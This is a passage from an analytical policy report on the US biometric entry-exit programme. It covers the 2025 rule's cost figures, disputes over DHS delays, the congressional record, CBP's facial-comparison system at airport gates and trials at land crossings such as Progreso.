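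CBP also reports that it has caught more than 2,000 impostors using facial comparison since 2018, but it caught them on entry, so they do not count towards the value of biometric exit.

### The accounts for 2017 to 2029

The 2025 rule, which lets DHS photograph all foreign nationals on entry and exit, came with an economic analysis covering both the trials since 2017 and the years to 2029. The totals are in millions of 2024 dollars.

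| | Undiscounted | Discounted at 3 percent | Discounted at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 1,625 | 1,300 | 993 |
| Savings | 765 | 578 | 406 |
| Net cost | 860 | 722 | 587 |

CBP entered "None" where the analysis calls for a monetary value of the benefits. It described better security and the identification of overstays as the main benefits but could not price them. CBP was more cautious than DHS had been in the 2008 analysis, which claimed more than $1 billion in undiscounted benefits.

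The net cost of $722 million also makes biometric exit look better than it was, because it covers a combined entry and exit programme whose savings come mainly from faster entry. An officer who can identify an arriving traveller from a photograph no longer has to scan a passport or take fingerprints each time. Exit had no comparable saving. CBP predicted in 2020 that cameras would speed up boarding, but when it timed the process at airports in 2021, they added a few seconds per passenger. CBP thinks the delay may since have shrunk or become a saving, because pandemic rules were still in force during the study.

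Stopping the programme in 2025 would not have recovered the $572 million net cost incurred through 2024, about two-thirds of the undiscounted total. For 2025 to 2029, CBP expects a further net cost of $287 million before discounting, or about $57 million a year. To justify continuing, the security benefits of the combined programme would have to be worth that much each year, a much easier test than the one the 2008 plan faced.

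The programme has also become cheaper. The 2008 plan would have cost about $355 million a year in the dollars of the time. CBP expects the current programme, which also covers entry, to cost an average of $158.5 million a year from 2025 to 2029, before savings. In 2020 CBP estimated that cameras would cost airlines $5,000 to $20,000 per gate. Equipping all 2,500 or so departure gates would therefore cost at most about $50 million. Carriers would have paid $2.7 billion under the earlier plan, although that sum also covered staff and ten years of operation.

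None of these totals includes exit by land. CBP did not estimate that cost because it has not decided how to photograph people leaving by road or on foot. It also left out exit by sea, private aircraft and vehicles entering by land. The 2003 estimate of about $3 billion for land facilities assumed entry and exit halls at every port, which CBP may never build, but it suggests how much the totals could be missing. The published $1.3 billion covers the easier parts of the system, and nobody has published a current estimate for all of it.

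Some public commenters on the proposed rule called it a waste of government resources. DHS disagreed and added that Congress had ordered the system and decided where the money should go. That is a fair defence of the department, but it does not answer the objection to the programme, since Congress can order something that costs more than it is worth.

### What happens after the system finds an overstay

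The benefits of better records depend on what officials do with them. Suppose the Brazilian engineer had never driven to Mexico and was still living in Houston after 31 August. The existing system would correctly list her as a suspected in-country overstay. Cameras at every airport would confirm she had not flown out, but they would not supply her address, so ICE would still have to find her.

There were nearly half a million suspected in-country overstays for fiscal year 2024 alone. The 2025 rule uses the fiscal year 2023 total of 565,155 overstays, or 1.45 percent of visitors by air and sea. That total also includes people who left late. ICE already had a long backlog in 2017. When investigators already have far more names than they can pursue, a longer or more certain list does not by itself lead to more arrests. DHS also acknowledged in 2020 that most overstays are fairly short and that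 many are accidental.

DHS replied in 2008 that accurate records would help ICE use its scarce staff better, which is plausible. If, for example, 15 percent of investigators' leads concerned people who had already left, removing all of those leads would let the same staff investigate about 18 percent more people who might still be in the country. Airport cameras would achieve only part of that gain, because they can't record departures by road, and improving the databases could fix some of the remaining errors more cheaply.

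Overstaying can bar a person from returning for years, and a consular officer can refuse the next visa. The government also uses overstay rates to decide which countries' citizens may visit without a visa. In 2003 it removed Uruguay from the Visa Waiver Program, partly because its citizens' apparent overstay rate was 37 percent, more than twice the average for visitors arriving by air. Records are valuable for these decisions even when ICE never opens a case, but for most travellers a passenger list is enough to show who left and when.

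### Benefits that are hard to price

Supporters of biometric exit can object that value per average traveller is the wrong measure for a system meant to catch a few dangerous people. Biometric entry would also look like poor value by that measure. By December 2008, US-VISIT had screened more than 130 million arriving foreign nationals, and officials had arrested, turned away or otherwise acted against about 3,800 of them on the basis of the results, according to DHS's *United States Visitor and Immigrant Status Indicator Technology Program* (2008). That is roughly one in 34,000, yet even Bier thought biometric entry worthwhile.

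The comparison only partly helps the supporters, because an officer who catches an impostor on entry can keep that person out, while a traveller on exit is already leaving. A match on exit can still identify a wanted criminal in time for an arrest, and a failed match can show that the visitor named on the ticket has stayed behind, but these benefits are likely to be rarer than those on entry.

The attacks of September 2001 are the usual example of what is at stake. In late August 2001, the authorities could not reliably determine whether Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, was still in the United States. A complete biographic system would probably have shown no departure for him, which would have been useful. But officials would also have had to consider whether a suspect had faked a departure or left without a record, and biometrics help most with faked departures. A low rate of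 impostors among ordinary travellers does not show that biometric checks are worthless, because people with a strong reason to deceive the government are the most likely to send somebody else to the airport.

Deterrence is even harder to measure. If travellers know that a borrowed ticket will fail at the gate, fewer will try it, and a successful system may then catch almost nobody. Commenters on the 2020 proposal noted that CBP had reported no impostors at airports in fiscal year 2020, and CBP replied that traffic had fallen by 42 percent that year. Neither fact shows whether the system deterred impostors or there were none to deter. National overstay rates don't settle the question either. DHS's estimate fell from 3.67 percent in fiscal year 2022 to 1.45 percent in 2023, far too sharply to attribute the change to the gradual spread of cameras.

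CBP could learn more by publishing how many gate photographs exposed an impostor or corrected a record that was wrong on the passenger list. Without those numbers, the most defensible conclusion is that biometrics add something at airports, and that this might be worth the combined programme's net cost of about $57 million a year, though the case was much weaker at the 2008 price.

The cost argument is weaker at the Mexican land border. No passenger list covers people who drive or walk into Mexico, so even a passport scan would add far more information there than a photograph adds at an airport gate. The government has focused its exit work mostly on places where it already had good records, and it still has no cost figure for collecting exit records at the land border, where it has almost none.

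## The view that agencies and Congress had little reason to finish

DHS could have narrowed the argument over cost by publishing its own current figures. It promised Congress an analysis in time for the 2016 budget but did not deliver one. Critics in both parties took failures like this as a sign that the department did not want to build the system.

### The case that DHS declined to act

Janice Kephart, a former lawyer for the 9/11 Commission, made the most detailed version of this case in *Implementation of an Entry-Exit System* (2013). She argued that biometric exit by air and sea had been ready to install since the airport trials of 2009. DHS's own evaluation had found that the trials "confirmed the ability to biometrically record the exit" of the visitors they covered. Fingerprint readers had since become faster, and she expected a check to take less than 20 seconds, rather than the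 67 seconds DHS had assumed in 2008.

Kephart argued that DHS had not acted on biometric exit because its leaders thought passenger lists were good enough and had exaggerated the cost and the delays, while airlines refused to collect the data. In early 2014, she wrote for the Center for Immigration Studies that Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security until 2013, had regarded biometric exit as a waste of time and money. She faulted both the Bush and Obama administrations for expanding the Visa Waiver Program without the exit system that Congress had tied to it.

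Many legislators shared her frustration. The House Judiciary Committee's *Implementation of an Entry-Exit System* (2013) records the hearing at which Kephart testified. The Republican chairman accused the administration of having "openly violated the law", and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, said the lack of progress had frustrated her too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Why Is the Biometric Exit Tracking System Still Not in Place?* (2016) records similar complaints at a hearing that January. Senator Thom Tillis pointed out that the country had reached the moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Senator Jeff Sessions, who chaired the hearing, thought that "a lack of will" was too kind a description and said "the will has been not to do it".

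Kephart's case is weakest on staffing. She assumed three officers for every four gates, at $50,000 each, for a total of $39 million a year. That pays for 780 officers, enough for about 1,040 gates if every officer is always on duty. CBP counted more than 2,000 departure gates. At her ratio and salary, staffing that many for 18 hours a day, as DHS assumed in 2008, would take about 4,700 officers working 40-hour weeks and cost some $240 million a year. John Wagner, the CBP official in charge of the programme, told the senators that doing the job with handheld devices would take "a few thousand" officers and probably $1 billion a year. His cost estimate looks too high, since it comes to more than $200,000 per officer even with 4,700 officers. Congress could have afforded a sum between the two estimates, but CBP could not have paid it from its existing budget for entry and exit policy and operations,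 for which Congress gave it $12.3 million in 2013.

For land borders, she proposed radio tags for vehicles, on the grounds that US-VISIT had tested them in 2005 and found them feasible. But GAO reported that in the tests at real crossings, the readers identified as few as 4 percent of departing vehicles.

### What other countries had built

Kephart also argued that other countries had already done what DHS said was too difficult. In 2014 she counted at least 17 with a successful biometric entry and exit system. But most of the airport systems she described in her 2013 testimony did something easier than Congress had ordered.

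| Place | What the system did, by Kephart's account | Did it check departing foreign visitors? |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Compared the irises of arriving passengers with those of people expelled earlier | No |
| Indonesia | Took faces and fingerprints from arriving travellers | No |
| France | Offered fingerprint gates at Charles de Gaulle airport, which had handled over a million departures | Only people who chose the gates |
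| Taiwan | Let registered citizens and foreign residents use automated gates | Only people who registered, though a wider system was planned |
| Ghana | Was installing entry and exit gates at all its ports | Planned |
| Saudi Arabia | Enrolled pilgrims' irises at Jeddah airport and identified them again on departure | Yes, for pilgrims |
| Manchester Airport, UK | Photographed all departing passengers as they entered the departure terminal and again as they left it | Yes, but Kephart mentions no match with arrival records |

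A compulsory exit system has to deal with everyone, including people who do not want to be identified, whereas a voluntary gate can send anyone it fails to recognise to an officer. Kephart also contrasted DHS's inaction at home with American help for biometric borders abroad, but in the Philippines that help consisted of two scanners for fingerprinting arrested foreigners.

Wagner told the senators that airports in Asia and Europe already had border checks for departing passengers. Manchester may be the best example for Kephart, because photographing passengers twice makes it harder for one person to pass the check and another to board. DHS had tried a similar idea with its kiosks and handheld validators before 2007.

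She had less evidence about land borders. The Emirates' system covered land ports, but only for arrivals. Singapore scanned the irises of about 50,000 workers who came in from Malaysia by motorcycle each day, which shows that a biometric check can work in a traffic lane. But those workers were stopping to enter the country, and most presumably used the same crossing every day. The foreign examples are good evidence that the devices worked, but they give little reason to think DHS could quickly have added a compulsory check to ports built without one.

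### Who gets the blame

CBP may have stalled because it had much more to lose from building a bad exit system than from building none, which is a simpler explanation than deliberate obstruction. If officers hold up a flight, passengers miss their connections and the airline complains the same day, whereas usually nobody notices an unrecorded departure. This would also explain why DHS finished the entry half on time, since an agency that admits a terrorist under a false name can expect to be blamed.

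CBP's handling of airline data fits this pattern. Wagner told the senators that CBP graded airlines on the accuracy of their arrival lists and fined them for errors, but did not do the same for departures. In 2014 two large carriers were sending faulty confirmations of who had boarded, so their passengers appeared never to have left. This distorted that year's overstay rates for every country.

ICE would have benefited most from better departure records, but it was making less use of the ones it had. *Wagner Responses to Questions for the Record* (2016) reports that the ICE branch responsible for deportations arrested 6,852 people for overstaying in fiscal year 2011 and 1,492 in 2015. The figures cover only people charged under one section of the law, but the fall is still large. According to Kephart, Julie Myers Wood, a former head of ICE who thought overstays were nobody's priority, told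 the House committee in 2013 that the agency's investigators spent 1.8 percent of their enforcement hours on them.

This explanation is an inference from how the agencies behaved, since officials never admitted it. Wagner repeatedly said he wanted to avoid "gridlock", but any competent manager would want that, and in 1998 Congress had ordered the agencies not to disrupt traffic at land borders. Sessions's claim of a "systematic effort" to block the system goes further than the evidence. The delay continued under presidents of both parties, which a lasting incentive explains better than a plan that new officials would have had to adopt each time.

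### From the INS to US-VISIT to CBP

Responsibility for biometric exit also kept moving between agencies. The Immigration and Naturalization Service received the original order in 1996. After Congress created DHS, the work went to the US-VISIT office, which knew about biometrics but did not run the ports. Kephart notes that CBP contributed to the trials without final say or accountability for the result. In March 2013 Congress gave the exit programme to CBP, moved the analysis of overstays to ICE and renamed what was left of US-VISIT the Office of Biometric Identity Management.

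The change was sensible, because CBP already inspected people on entry and would have to operate whatever system it chose. Even Kephart, who had once cited a proposal to move US-VISIT into CBP as one reason to doubt that exit would ever happen, saw CBP's new authority as a reason for hope by 2014. But the change also let the agency start again. DHS's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, surveyed more than 100 devices and tested the better ones on over 1,700 volunteers at a mock airport in Maryland. DHS had told the House that it would finish testing and have an operating concept by October 2014, but in January 2016 the directorate was still handing its results to CBP, which was planning another airport trial for later that year.

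GAO complained that DHS kept running trials without deciding how to judge them. Rebecca Gambler, who led GAO's work on the subject, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an internal DHS report of May 2012 had called for goals and an evaluation framework, which would set out what each trial should measure and what would count as success. DHS planned to act on this by May 2014 but had only a draft in January 2016. It had also missed its date for giving Congress the costs and benefits of the main options and could not offer a new one. GAO had reviewed the programme perhaps six to eight times and had not yet seen a plan for biometric exit.

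These findings are the critics' best evidence, because paperwork does not depend on airport layouts or camera technology. They do not show whether DHS was unwilling or just badly organised. Either way, the lack of official figures prolonged the dispute, because legislators had none to argue from. According to Kephart, Senator Charles Schumer said during the Senate's 2013 immigration debate that the system would cost $25 billion, about forty times her own highest estimate for the first year at airports and seaports.

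### How Congress weakened its own order

Congress did much to excuse the agencies at land borders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Border Improvement and Immigration Act of 1998* (1998) explains how the original order came to cover every port. In 1996 the House had passed a bill for trials at a few busy airports, and the Senate had passed a general order that did not cover land borders or seaports. Negotiators from the two chambers added the words "every alien" only when they merged the bills. Orrin Hatch, the committee's chairman and one of those negotiators, said it was "no fun to admit one was wrong", but that they had added the section with almost no debate.

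Objections to the law began within three months of its passage. In December 1996 Canada's ambassador wrote to the chairmen of the two immigration subcommittees, who assured him that they had not meant to impose new document requirements on Canadians. Justice Department lawyers concluded that the law covered every port, regardless of what Congress had meant. In July 1997 the Justice and State Departments formally asked Congress to limit the requirement to airports and commission a two-year study of land borders and seaports.

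Border businesses were more alarmed. At a Senate hearing in Detroit in October 1997, the president of the company that owned the Ambassador Bridge to Canada said that checking half of its 30,000 daily vehicles for 30 seconds each would add 3,750 minutes of work to a day of 1,440 minutes. His assumptions give 7,500 minutes, twice his figure, but comparing the total with a single day assumes there is only one lane. Six lanes open around the clock would provide 8,640 minutes, enough on average, though not at busy times. Among the other witnesses, a car-parts manufacturer said that a 20-minute delay could stop an assembly line, and a Vermont ski resort feared losing its Canadian day visitors.

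By mid-1998, opponents of exit controls at land borders included the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Governors' Association, Chrysler and Kraft Foods. Members of Congress got the INS to cancel trials in their districts. Lamar Smith, who had introduced the 1996 immigration bill in the House, signed a letter asking the INS to suspend a trial at Eagle Pass, Texas, because local people opposed it. In 2013 he told the House Judiciary Committee that the country was "long overdue" in putting a biometric system into operation.

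The Senate committee wanted to drop land borders and seaports from the law until the government had completed a study, and it specifically rejected keeping the requirement but postponing it. Congress chose to postpone it in October 1998, moving the land and sea deadline to March 2001. Krouse and Wasem record that Congress also set aside an extra $20 million to develop the system. In June 2000 Congress barred officials from using the section to impose new document requirements on anyone, which gave all travellers roughly the assurance that the Canadian ambassador had sought.

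This history explains the gap at land borders much better than the one at airports, where Canada's objections and the traffic on the Ambassador Bridge were irrelevant. The Senate committee saw no reason to delay exit records at airports, and the INS had testified that it could have a preliminary system at the largest ones by the autumn of 1998.

Congress's main failure at airports was to give orders without the means to carry them out. Wagner complained in 2016 that CBP could not compel airports to provide space. In 2013 Schumer had proposed an amendment requiring airports to provide it free to the government, but it never became law. Congress did not offer substantial dedicated funding until December 2015, and Wagner confirmed that CBP had not requested it.

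Exit had by then become part of the wider fight over immigration. In 2013 Sessions proposed that people gaining legal status under the Senate's reform bill should not receive permanent residence until biometric exit was working at every port. If the bill's supporters had voted for this, they could have left millions of people waiting for a system that was already years late. The amendment failed, and the committee instead adopted one from Hatch that required biometric exit at the ten busiest international airports. The reform bill never became law.

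### When Congress attached a penalty

Most of the deadlines carried no penalty, so DHS lost little by missing them. Legislators tried a few times to change that.

| What DHS had to do | What it stood to lose | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Set up biometric exit at airports (2007 act) | The power to waive a limit on visa refusals for countries joining the Visa Waiver Program | The power expired, with no exit system in place |
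| Produce a plan, a pilot and a report on air exit (appropriations act for 2009) | Some of the programme's funds | The Detroit and Atlanta trials |
| Complete biometric entry and exit (House vote, June 2013) | Money for official receptions | No exit system |
| Publish an overstay report within 30 days (appropriations act, December 2015) | $13 million for the Secretary's office | A report in January 2016 |

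The visa-waiver penalty was the most serious attempt to force DHS to build the system, while the vote on receptions was largely symbolic. A country normally needs a visa refusal rate below 3 percent to join the visa-waiver programme, and the penalty removed the power to waive that limit, which was useful for rewarding allies. But this mostly hurt countries that hoped to join, and it gave CBP no gates or officers. Wagner told the senators that refusal rates were the better test of which countries should qualify anyway.

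The $13 million condition worked quickly, though it may be only part of the reason DHS published an overstay estimate. HSToday reports that neither DHS nor the INS had given Congress regular annual overstay rates since 1994. DHS published its estimate for fiscal year 2015 the day before the January 2016 hearing, and Tillis, whose office had pushed for the penalty, noted that DHS had met the deadline. But the Secretary had seen a draft of an earlier report by February 2014, and Wagner wrote that DHS had withheld earlier years' figures because the data were unreliable. The published report left out students and many workers, and Senator Chuck Grassley said it did not satisfy the law.

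Both conditions that worked required a trial or a report, which DHS could produce within months. A similar threat could not have produced exit checks at every port, because the department could not have built them before the money ran out. Congress might have done better to tie money to intermediate steps, such as the evaluation framework GAO wanted or a costed plan for the ten busiest airports.

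### The agencies' reply

At the January 2016 hearing, Senator Mike Lee asked Wagner whether DHS had a goal date for finishing the system. Wagner said he did not have one. Lee, who was 44, then asked whether he could expect to see it in his lifetime, and Wagner said yes.

Wagner argued in his defence that Congress had ordered a system nobody had shown could work in American ports. International flights left from gates throughout an airport, alongside domestic flights. A fingerprint taken at the security checkpoint was weak evidence of departure, because the traveller could then hand over the boarding pass and walk out of the airport. Fingerprinting at the gate would give better evidence, but someone had to separate the foreign passengers from the citizens and process them before the flight left. Wagner thought officers with handheld devices could manage this at small and medium-sized airports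 but not in Atlanta. He said he could easily produce a plan for a system that took two hours to board a plane, but it would not be feasible.

He also told the senators that technology was not the obstacle. FCW's *Senate panel complains of slow progress at DHS on biometric exit tracking* quotes DHS's written testimony for the same hearing, in which the department said that a viable system depended on "emerging technologies". The two statements are compatible if Wagner meant fingerprint readers and DHS meant devices that could identify passengers without making them stop.

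The reply is convincing for land borders. The INS had said from the beginning that it lacked the facilities, and two departments had asked Congress to change the law. Between 2009 and 2011 CBP ran another trial in Arizona, for temporary workers leaving the country. The fingerprint kiosks stood beside the exit lanes, so anyone in a vehicle had to park and get out. The main lesson, Wagner wrote, was that the land ports were unsuitable for collecting biometrics from people leaving by car.

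The reply is weaker for airports, because DHS already had one method from the Detroit trial that worked with enough staff. The department could have told Congress what that method would cost nationally and asked for the money. Congress might well have refused, but it would then have openly shared the responsibility.

Lofgren quoted a Heritage Foundation witness who had said in 2011 that if the mandate had been easy, the government would have met it in the 1990s. The witness had a fair point that the task was not simple, but the argument assumes that officials tried hard throughout, and GAO's findings give reason to doubt that. By January 2016, however, CBP was preparing to test a different approach at the Otay Mesa crossing in California, photographing the faces and irises of departing pedestrians as they walked past.

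## What moved when the technology and the partners changed

In 2016, the year Wagner told the senators he had no completion date, CBP began putting facial recognition cameras at a few airport departure gates. Within seven years it was photographing most foreign visitors who left by air. Airports still had no departure halls, and no law forced airlines to help. The later record is therefore a useful test of the three explanations for the delay, although several other things changed around the same time.

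### From passenger list to photograph

CBP's matching system is called the Traveler Verification Service. It works in four steps, which DHS sets out in the 2025 rule:

1. Before the flight, the airline sends CBP its passenger list, as it already had to.
2. CBP finds photographs of the people on the list from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border inspections. Software turns each one into a template, a numerical description of the face. The templates for one flight form its "gallery".
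3. A camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and the software compares the new picture with the gallery.
4. If the software finds a match, the passenger boards. If not, an airline employee checks the passport by eye, and CBP's outbound officers get an alert on their phones.

The gallery is small because the passenger list has narrowed the search. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger for another once in every million comparisons. A person who is not in a gallery of 300 then has about a 0.03 percent chance of being matched to someone in it. If CBP searched a database of 100 million photographs, the same software would return about 100 wrong matches per search. A small gallery is also quicker to search. CBP's limit for wrongly accepted travellers is 0.1 percent, and it estimates the actual rate at 0.02 percent.

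The cameras needed no departure hall because passengers already pass the gate one at a time, and DHS says the equipment fits there without changes to the building. CBP also already had photographs to compare with, but no stock of iris scans. CBP considered matching each traveller only with the photograph on her passport chip, but airlines would have had to buy chip readers, and each passenger would have had to stop and open her passport.

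Facial recognition replaced fingerprinting because it was faster, not because it was more accurate. The camera adds seconds to boarding, while the quicker fingerprint device in Detroit took half a minute. CBP estimates that its facial recognition system correctly matches at least 98 percent of travellers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, found in 2020 that contact fingerprint readers were generally more than 99.5 percent accurate when they scanned several fingers.

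DHS had learned from its kiosks and radio tags that even a good device can fail if it is badly arranged. Defense Daily's *For Biometric Exit Checks at Airports Human Factors Good Instruction Are Key* describes a DHS evaluation in which changing the layout cut matching accuracy from 97 percent to 28 percent.

The fourth step is the weakest. In the case of the suspect who gave his airline ticket to a relative, the gallery would contain the suspect's photograph, so the relative should fail to match. But an airline employee would then compare the relative's face with the suspect's passport, and a close family resemblance might get the relative through. On a flight with 300 passengers, a 98 percent match rate also leaves about six genuine travellers unmatched. Some would match on a second try, but others, such as first-time visitors who did not need a visa, would have no photograph in the gallery.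 The relative would be one of several unmatched passengers, and the airline may call CBP but does not have to. The camera's value against impostors therefore depends on how often officers respond to the alerts.

### Why the airlines agreed

By February 2020, Wagner (2020) could tell a House committee that IATA, which had opposed the 2008 plan, publicly supported CBP's use of biometrics.

The main difference was that airlines now benefited from taking part. Regulations already required them to check that each passenger was the person named in the passport, and a facial match does that for them. Some airlines also accept the match in place of a boarding pass, so passengers can board themselves. CBP runs the matching service, while the airline or airport chooses and pays for the cameras. Airlines could also see uses for facial recognition at check-in and baggage drop, and the pandemic made contactless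 boarding more attractive. Airlines bought cameras sooner than CBP had expected.

The terms were also easier. Participation is voluntary, so airlines can keep checking passports by hand, and there are no fines. Staff can skip the camera for families with children or passengers with disabilities. But DHS refused the airlines' request for blanket protection against lawsuits over discrimination or privacy breaches, and it requires them to delete the photographs as soon as they have sent them to CBP.

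CBP had its own reason to prefer this arrangement. It told Congress in testimony that air travel was growing by 4.9 percent a year and that it had to handle the increase "without significant personnel and infrastructure investments". With airline staff operating the cameras, CBP could expand biometric exit without hiring the thousands of officers that Wagner had thought handheld devices would require.

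It is unclear whether the technology or the terms did more to persuade the airlines. No airline took part in the 2009 fingerprint trials, which suggests that making the work voluntary was not enough. But the compulsory plan was still pending then, so carriers had a reason not to help prove it could work. I suspect both mattered. Airlines had little reason to volunteer for a job that slowed boarding, and they might have fought even a quick process if it came with fines.

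### How many travellers the cameras reach

In 2023 the cameras were operating at 44 airports. Kolker reports that CBP was collecting biometrics from about 80 percent of the departing air travellers it covered, then foreign nationals aged 14 to 79. CBP had planned to reach 97 percent by 2024, but DHS acknowledged in October 2025 that it still had not.

More recent totals are larger but less informative. El Imparcial's *CBP verifica la identidad de más de mil millones de viajeros* (2026) reports that CBP had verified more than a billion travellers by face and detected 600,000 overstays. The system also operates at seaports and land crossings, so the traveller total does not measure the share of departing air passengers it now reaches. The overstay figure has the same weakness as CBP's earlier total.

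The 80 percent figure also matters for security, because a match rate of 98 percent applies only to people who stand in front of a camera. In 2023, about one covered traveller in five left with no biometric record. Someone planning to send an impostor could choose a flight without cameras, and CBP's website lists the places that have them.

CBP publishes that list partly because of GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 audit that recommended that CBP address problems with privacy and system performance. CBP accepted the recommendations and relaunched its website that September, with the list of locations, copies of its privacy signs and instructions for declining a photograph. US citizens have a right to decline, but they can use it only if they know about it. In a 2021 study at airports, about 0.28 percent of departing travellers opted out. This could mean that few people object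 or that few notice the signs. DHS admitted in 2025 that some locations may have lacked adequate signs, and that some citizens who declined said staff had then told them they could not board.

NIST found that facial recognition products varied widely in accuracy, including in how often they mistook people from particular groups for someone else. CBP says the accuracy of its own matching does not differ measurably by age, sex or nationality. It does not record travellers' race, so it uses nationality instead, which is a poor substitute for countries with mixed populations.

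### What the 2025 rule permits and leaves open

DHS proposed the current rule in November 2020 and finalized it in October 2025 without substantive changes. Most of the 320 comments opposed it, many on grounds of privacy or immigration policy. The rule took effect on 26 December 2025. It lets DHS photograph foreign nationals of any age at any place of departure, including private boat docks that are not official ports. A visitor who refuses can be found to have violated the terms of her stay.

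The rule also removed a limit of 15 airports and seaports for exit trials. DHS says the limit had hindered expansion, but voluntary partnerships had already put cameras in almost three times as many airports. The limit was in DHS's own regulations, so DHS could have proposed removing it much earlier. The five years between the proposal and the final rule are some evidence of slow administration, although the pandemic and two changes of president happened during that time.

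Privacy groups object to how long the government can keep the photographs, but their objection did not stop the rule. CBP discards photographs of US citizens within 12 hours, but DHS can hold some records of foreign visitors for up to 75 years. According to Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit CBP to photograph all noncitizens*, the American Civil Liberties Union warned that an entry-exit tool could become a long-term tracking system. DHS replies that the programme is not for surveillance and uses only cameras installed for identity checks.

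CBP expects to finish biometric entry and exit at all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years of the rule, or between late 2028 and late 2030. That forecast deserves some caution because CBP has already missed one target and airlines' participation is still voluntary. If an airline declines, CBP can send officers to make periodic checks, but that brings back the staffing problem.

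The rule gives CBP authority over land exits but doesn't specify how CBP will use it. DHS wrote that CBP currently "does not have a feasible solution" for people leaving by land or sea or entering by car. Some commenters wanted DHS to wait until CBP had one. DHS answered that it needed the new authority to continue testing.

CBP will suspend facial comparison at land ports or on departure by sea if it causes significant delays, until average processing time falls below 125 percent of the time for a manual check. At a booth where a manual check takes 20 seconds, the limit would be 25 seconds. The limit's meaning is less clear on a road out of the country, where most drivers currently face no check.

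### Trials at the land border

CBP had been trying cameras at land crossings for almost as long as at airports. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Biometric Entry Exit Update CBP Developing Land Border Process* describes the earlier trial at Otay Mesa in California. Pedestrians entering the country placed their documents on a scanner and looked for a few seconds at a camera that recorded their faces and irises. CBP then tried a series of devices to identify people leaving the country on foot.

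Photographing people in vehicles proved harder. CBP's *Land Border Integration Division Anzalduas Technology Demonstration* traces that work to a project in 2017. A pilot followed at the Anzalduas bridge in Texas in 2018 and 2019, and in September 2021 CBP approved another demonstration there, for vehicles entering the country. In 2018 a CBP official, Colleen Manaher, said that identifying 50 percent of individuals would be "a home run", according to Biometric Update's *CBP to test facial recognition on passengers in moving vehicles*. CBP requires 97 percent at airports. GovCIO Media's *CBP's Digital Identity Plan Hones In on Advanced Biometrics Tech* reports that companies later demonstrated equipment for vehicle lanes at the Mariposa crossing in Nogales. DHS had tested its radio tags at the same crossing nearly two decades before.

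The most promising recent trial involved pedestrians. Edwards (2026), in *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit*, relays DHS's account of tests on the Progreso International Bridge in Texas in spring 2026. CBP had asked DHS's research directorate in October 2025 for a way to confirm that people on foot had left. The directorate invited six companies to its test site in Maryland, chose three systems and built a replica of the exit where the companies could try them before the bridge tests.

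At Progreso, the companies mounted cameras at several heights to photograph people as they walked past. Their software tracked each person through a three-dimensional model of the area and checked whether a picture was good enough to send to CBP's matching service. It had to work day and night, on people who walked at different speeds and wore hats or sunglasses or carried umbrellas. One of the companies, NEC, said it had captured high-quality images of thousands of pedestrians a day. Larry Panetta, who runs CBP's biometrics office, said the image capture "exceeded expectations" and could help CBP make better use of its staff.

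These results are encouraging, but they concern only taking pictures. DHS's account, as Edwards relays it, does not include how many pedestrians the cameras missed or how many faces the matching service identified. Both the company and the agency had an interest in describing the trial favourably. A useful departure record must also be matched to the right arrival record, which is harder without a passenger list.

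CBP can build a local gallery from photographs of people who often use a particular crossing, but the Brazilian engineer who drove out through Laredo had never crossed there before, so even a perfect picture of her would have no match. CBP could instead search photographs of every visitor in the country. With a gallery of five million people and one error per million comparisons, each search would return about five wrong faces. Better software would reduce that number, so this obstacle may be shrinking, since CBP's supplier ranks among the top five in most categories of NIST's tests, including on galleries much larger than CBP's.

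### Entry against exit, air against land

*Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* (McConvey, 2026) reports that land exits and vehicle screening were still incomplete by October 2026. The table shows how far CBP's use of facial comparison had spread in each setting, leaving out the older fingerprint checks on entry.

| How people travel | On entry | On exit |
|---|---|---|
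| Commercial flights | Nationwide by the end of 2022 | About 80 percent of covered travellers in 2023 |
| Ships | In full operation by the 2025 rule | No settled method |
| Land, on foot | All 185 crossing sites by the end of 2022 | Trials |
| Land, by car | Trials | Trials |

CBP produced all of these results under the same laws. Differences in buildings, costs and incentives can explain why it finished some parts of the system and not others, and the comparisons help separate the effects of each. A general refusal to build the system, which Sessions alleged, cannot easily explain why only some parts were finished.

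Entry and exit by air use the same matching service and similar passenger lists. DHS says CBP could finish the entry side quickly because equipment for photographing visitors was already in place, which supports the view that the ports were not ready for exit. But CBP also controls the arrival halls, where cameras save its officers time. At the departure gate, it depended on airlines and had no such benefit. Comparing entry with exit therefore doesn't show how much of the delay came from a lack of space and how much from the lack of a benefit to CBP, and the arrival halls themselves exist because governments have long cared more about who comes in.

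The same difference appears at a single crossing, Progreso. CBP began scanning the faces of pedestrians entering there in February 2020, according to Nextgov's *CBP Expands Facial Recognition Program to Another Southern Border Crossing* (2020). The exit trial came six years later. Entering pedestrians had to stop and show a document to an officer, which gave CBP a good picture and something to compare it with. But once CBP asked for a trial on the bridge, it began within months, so low priority may explain part of the six-year delay.

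The contrast between pedestrians and cars on entry is more informative. CBP has officers at both and a strong reason to identify everyone coming in, yet it has finished the system for pedestrians and is still testing the one for cars. The difficulty of photographing several people through a car's windows explains this better than weak motivation does, at least as long as CBP is unwilling to make them get out.

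Biometric exit by sea has been delayed even though ships have passenger lists and cruise lines already use cameras when passengers return, which saves about an hour and a quarter per ship. DHS expects exit by sea to resemble exit by air. Neither the port nor the technology seems to be a serious obstacle, so low value or low priority is a more likely reason for the delay. The cruises that use those cameras start and end at the same American port, so a photograph of passengers leaving adds little because they will be back within days.

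The contrast between air and land exits fits both the explanation based on ports and technology and the one based on incentives, because the two settings differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. An airport gate has a passenger list, a queue and a company that benefits from faster identification. A road into Mexico has none of these, and local businesses have opposed anything that slows traffic.

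The change at airports after 2016 is also hard to attribute to one cause. CBP took charge of exit in 2013, Congress provided dedicated money in December 2015, and facial recognition became good enough to use at about the same time. Any of these could have helped. The airports' progress shows that biometric exit did not require departure halls or compulsory work by airlines. But that doesn't mean DHS was right to wait, because officers in Detroit had already collected fingerprints at the gate in 2009, though that took more staff.

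Progreso could provide a clearer test of whether the technology is holding up biometric exit. If CBP publishes match rates there close to those at airports and still does not install cameras at other pedestrian exits, it will be much harder to blame the technology.

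## Whether other verification mandates met the same fate

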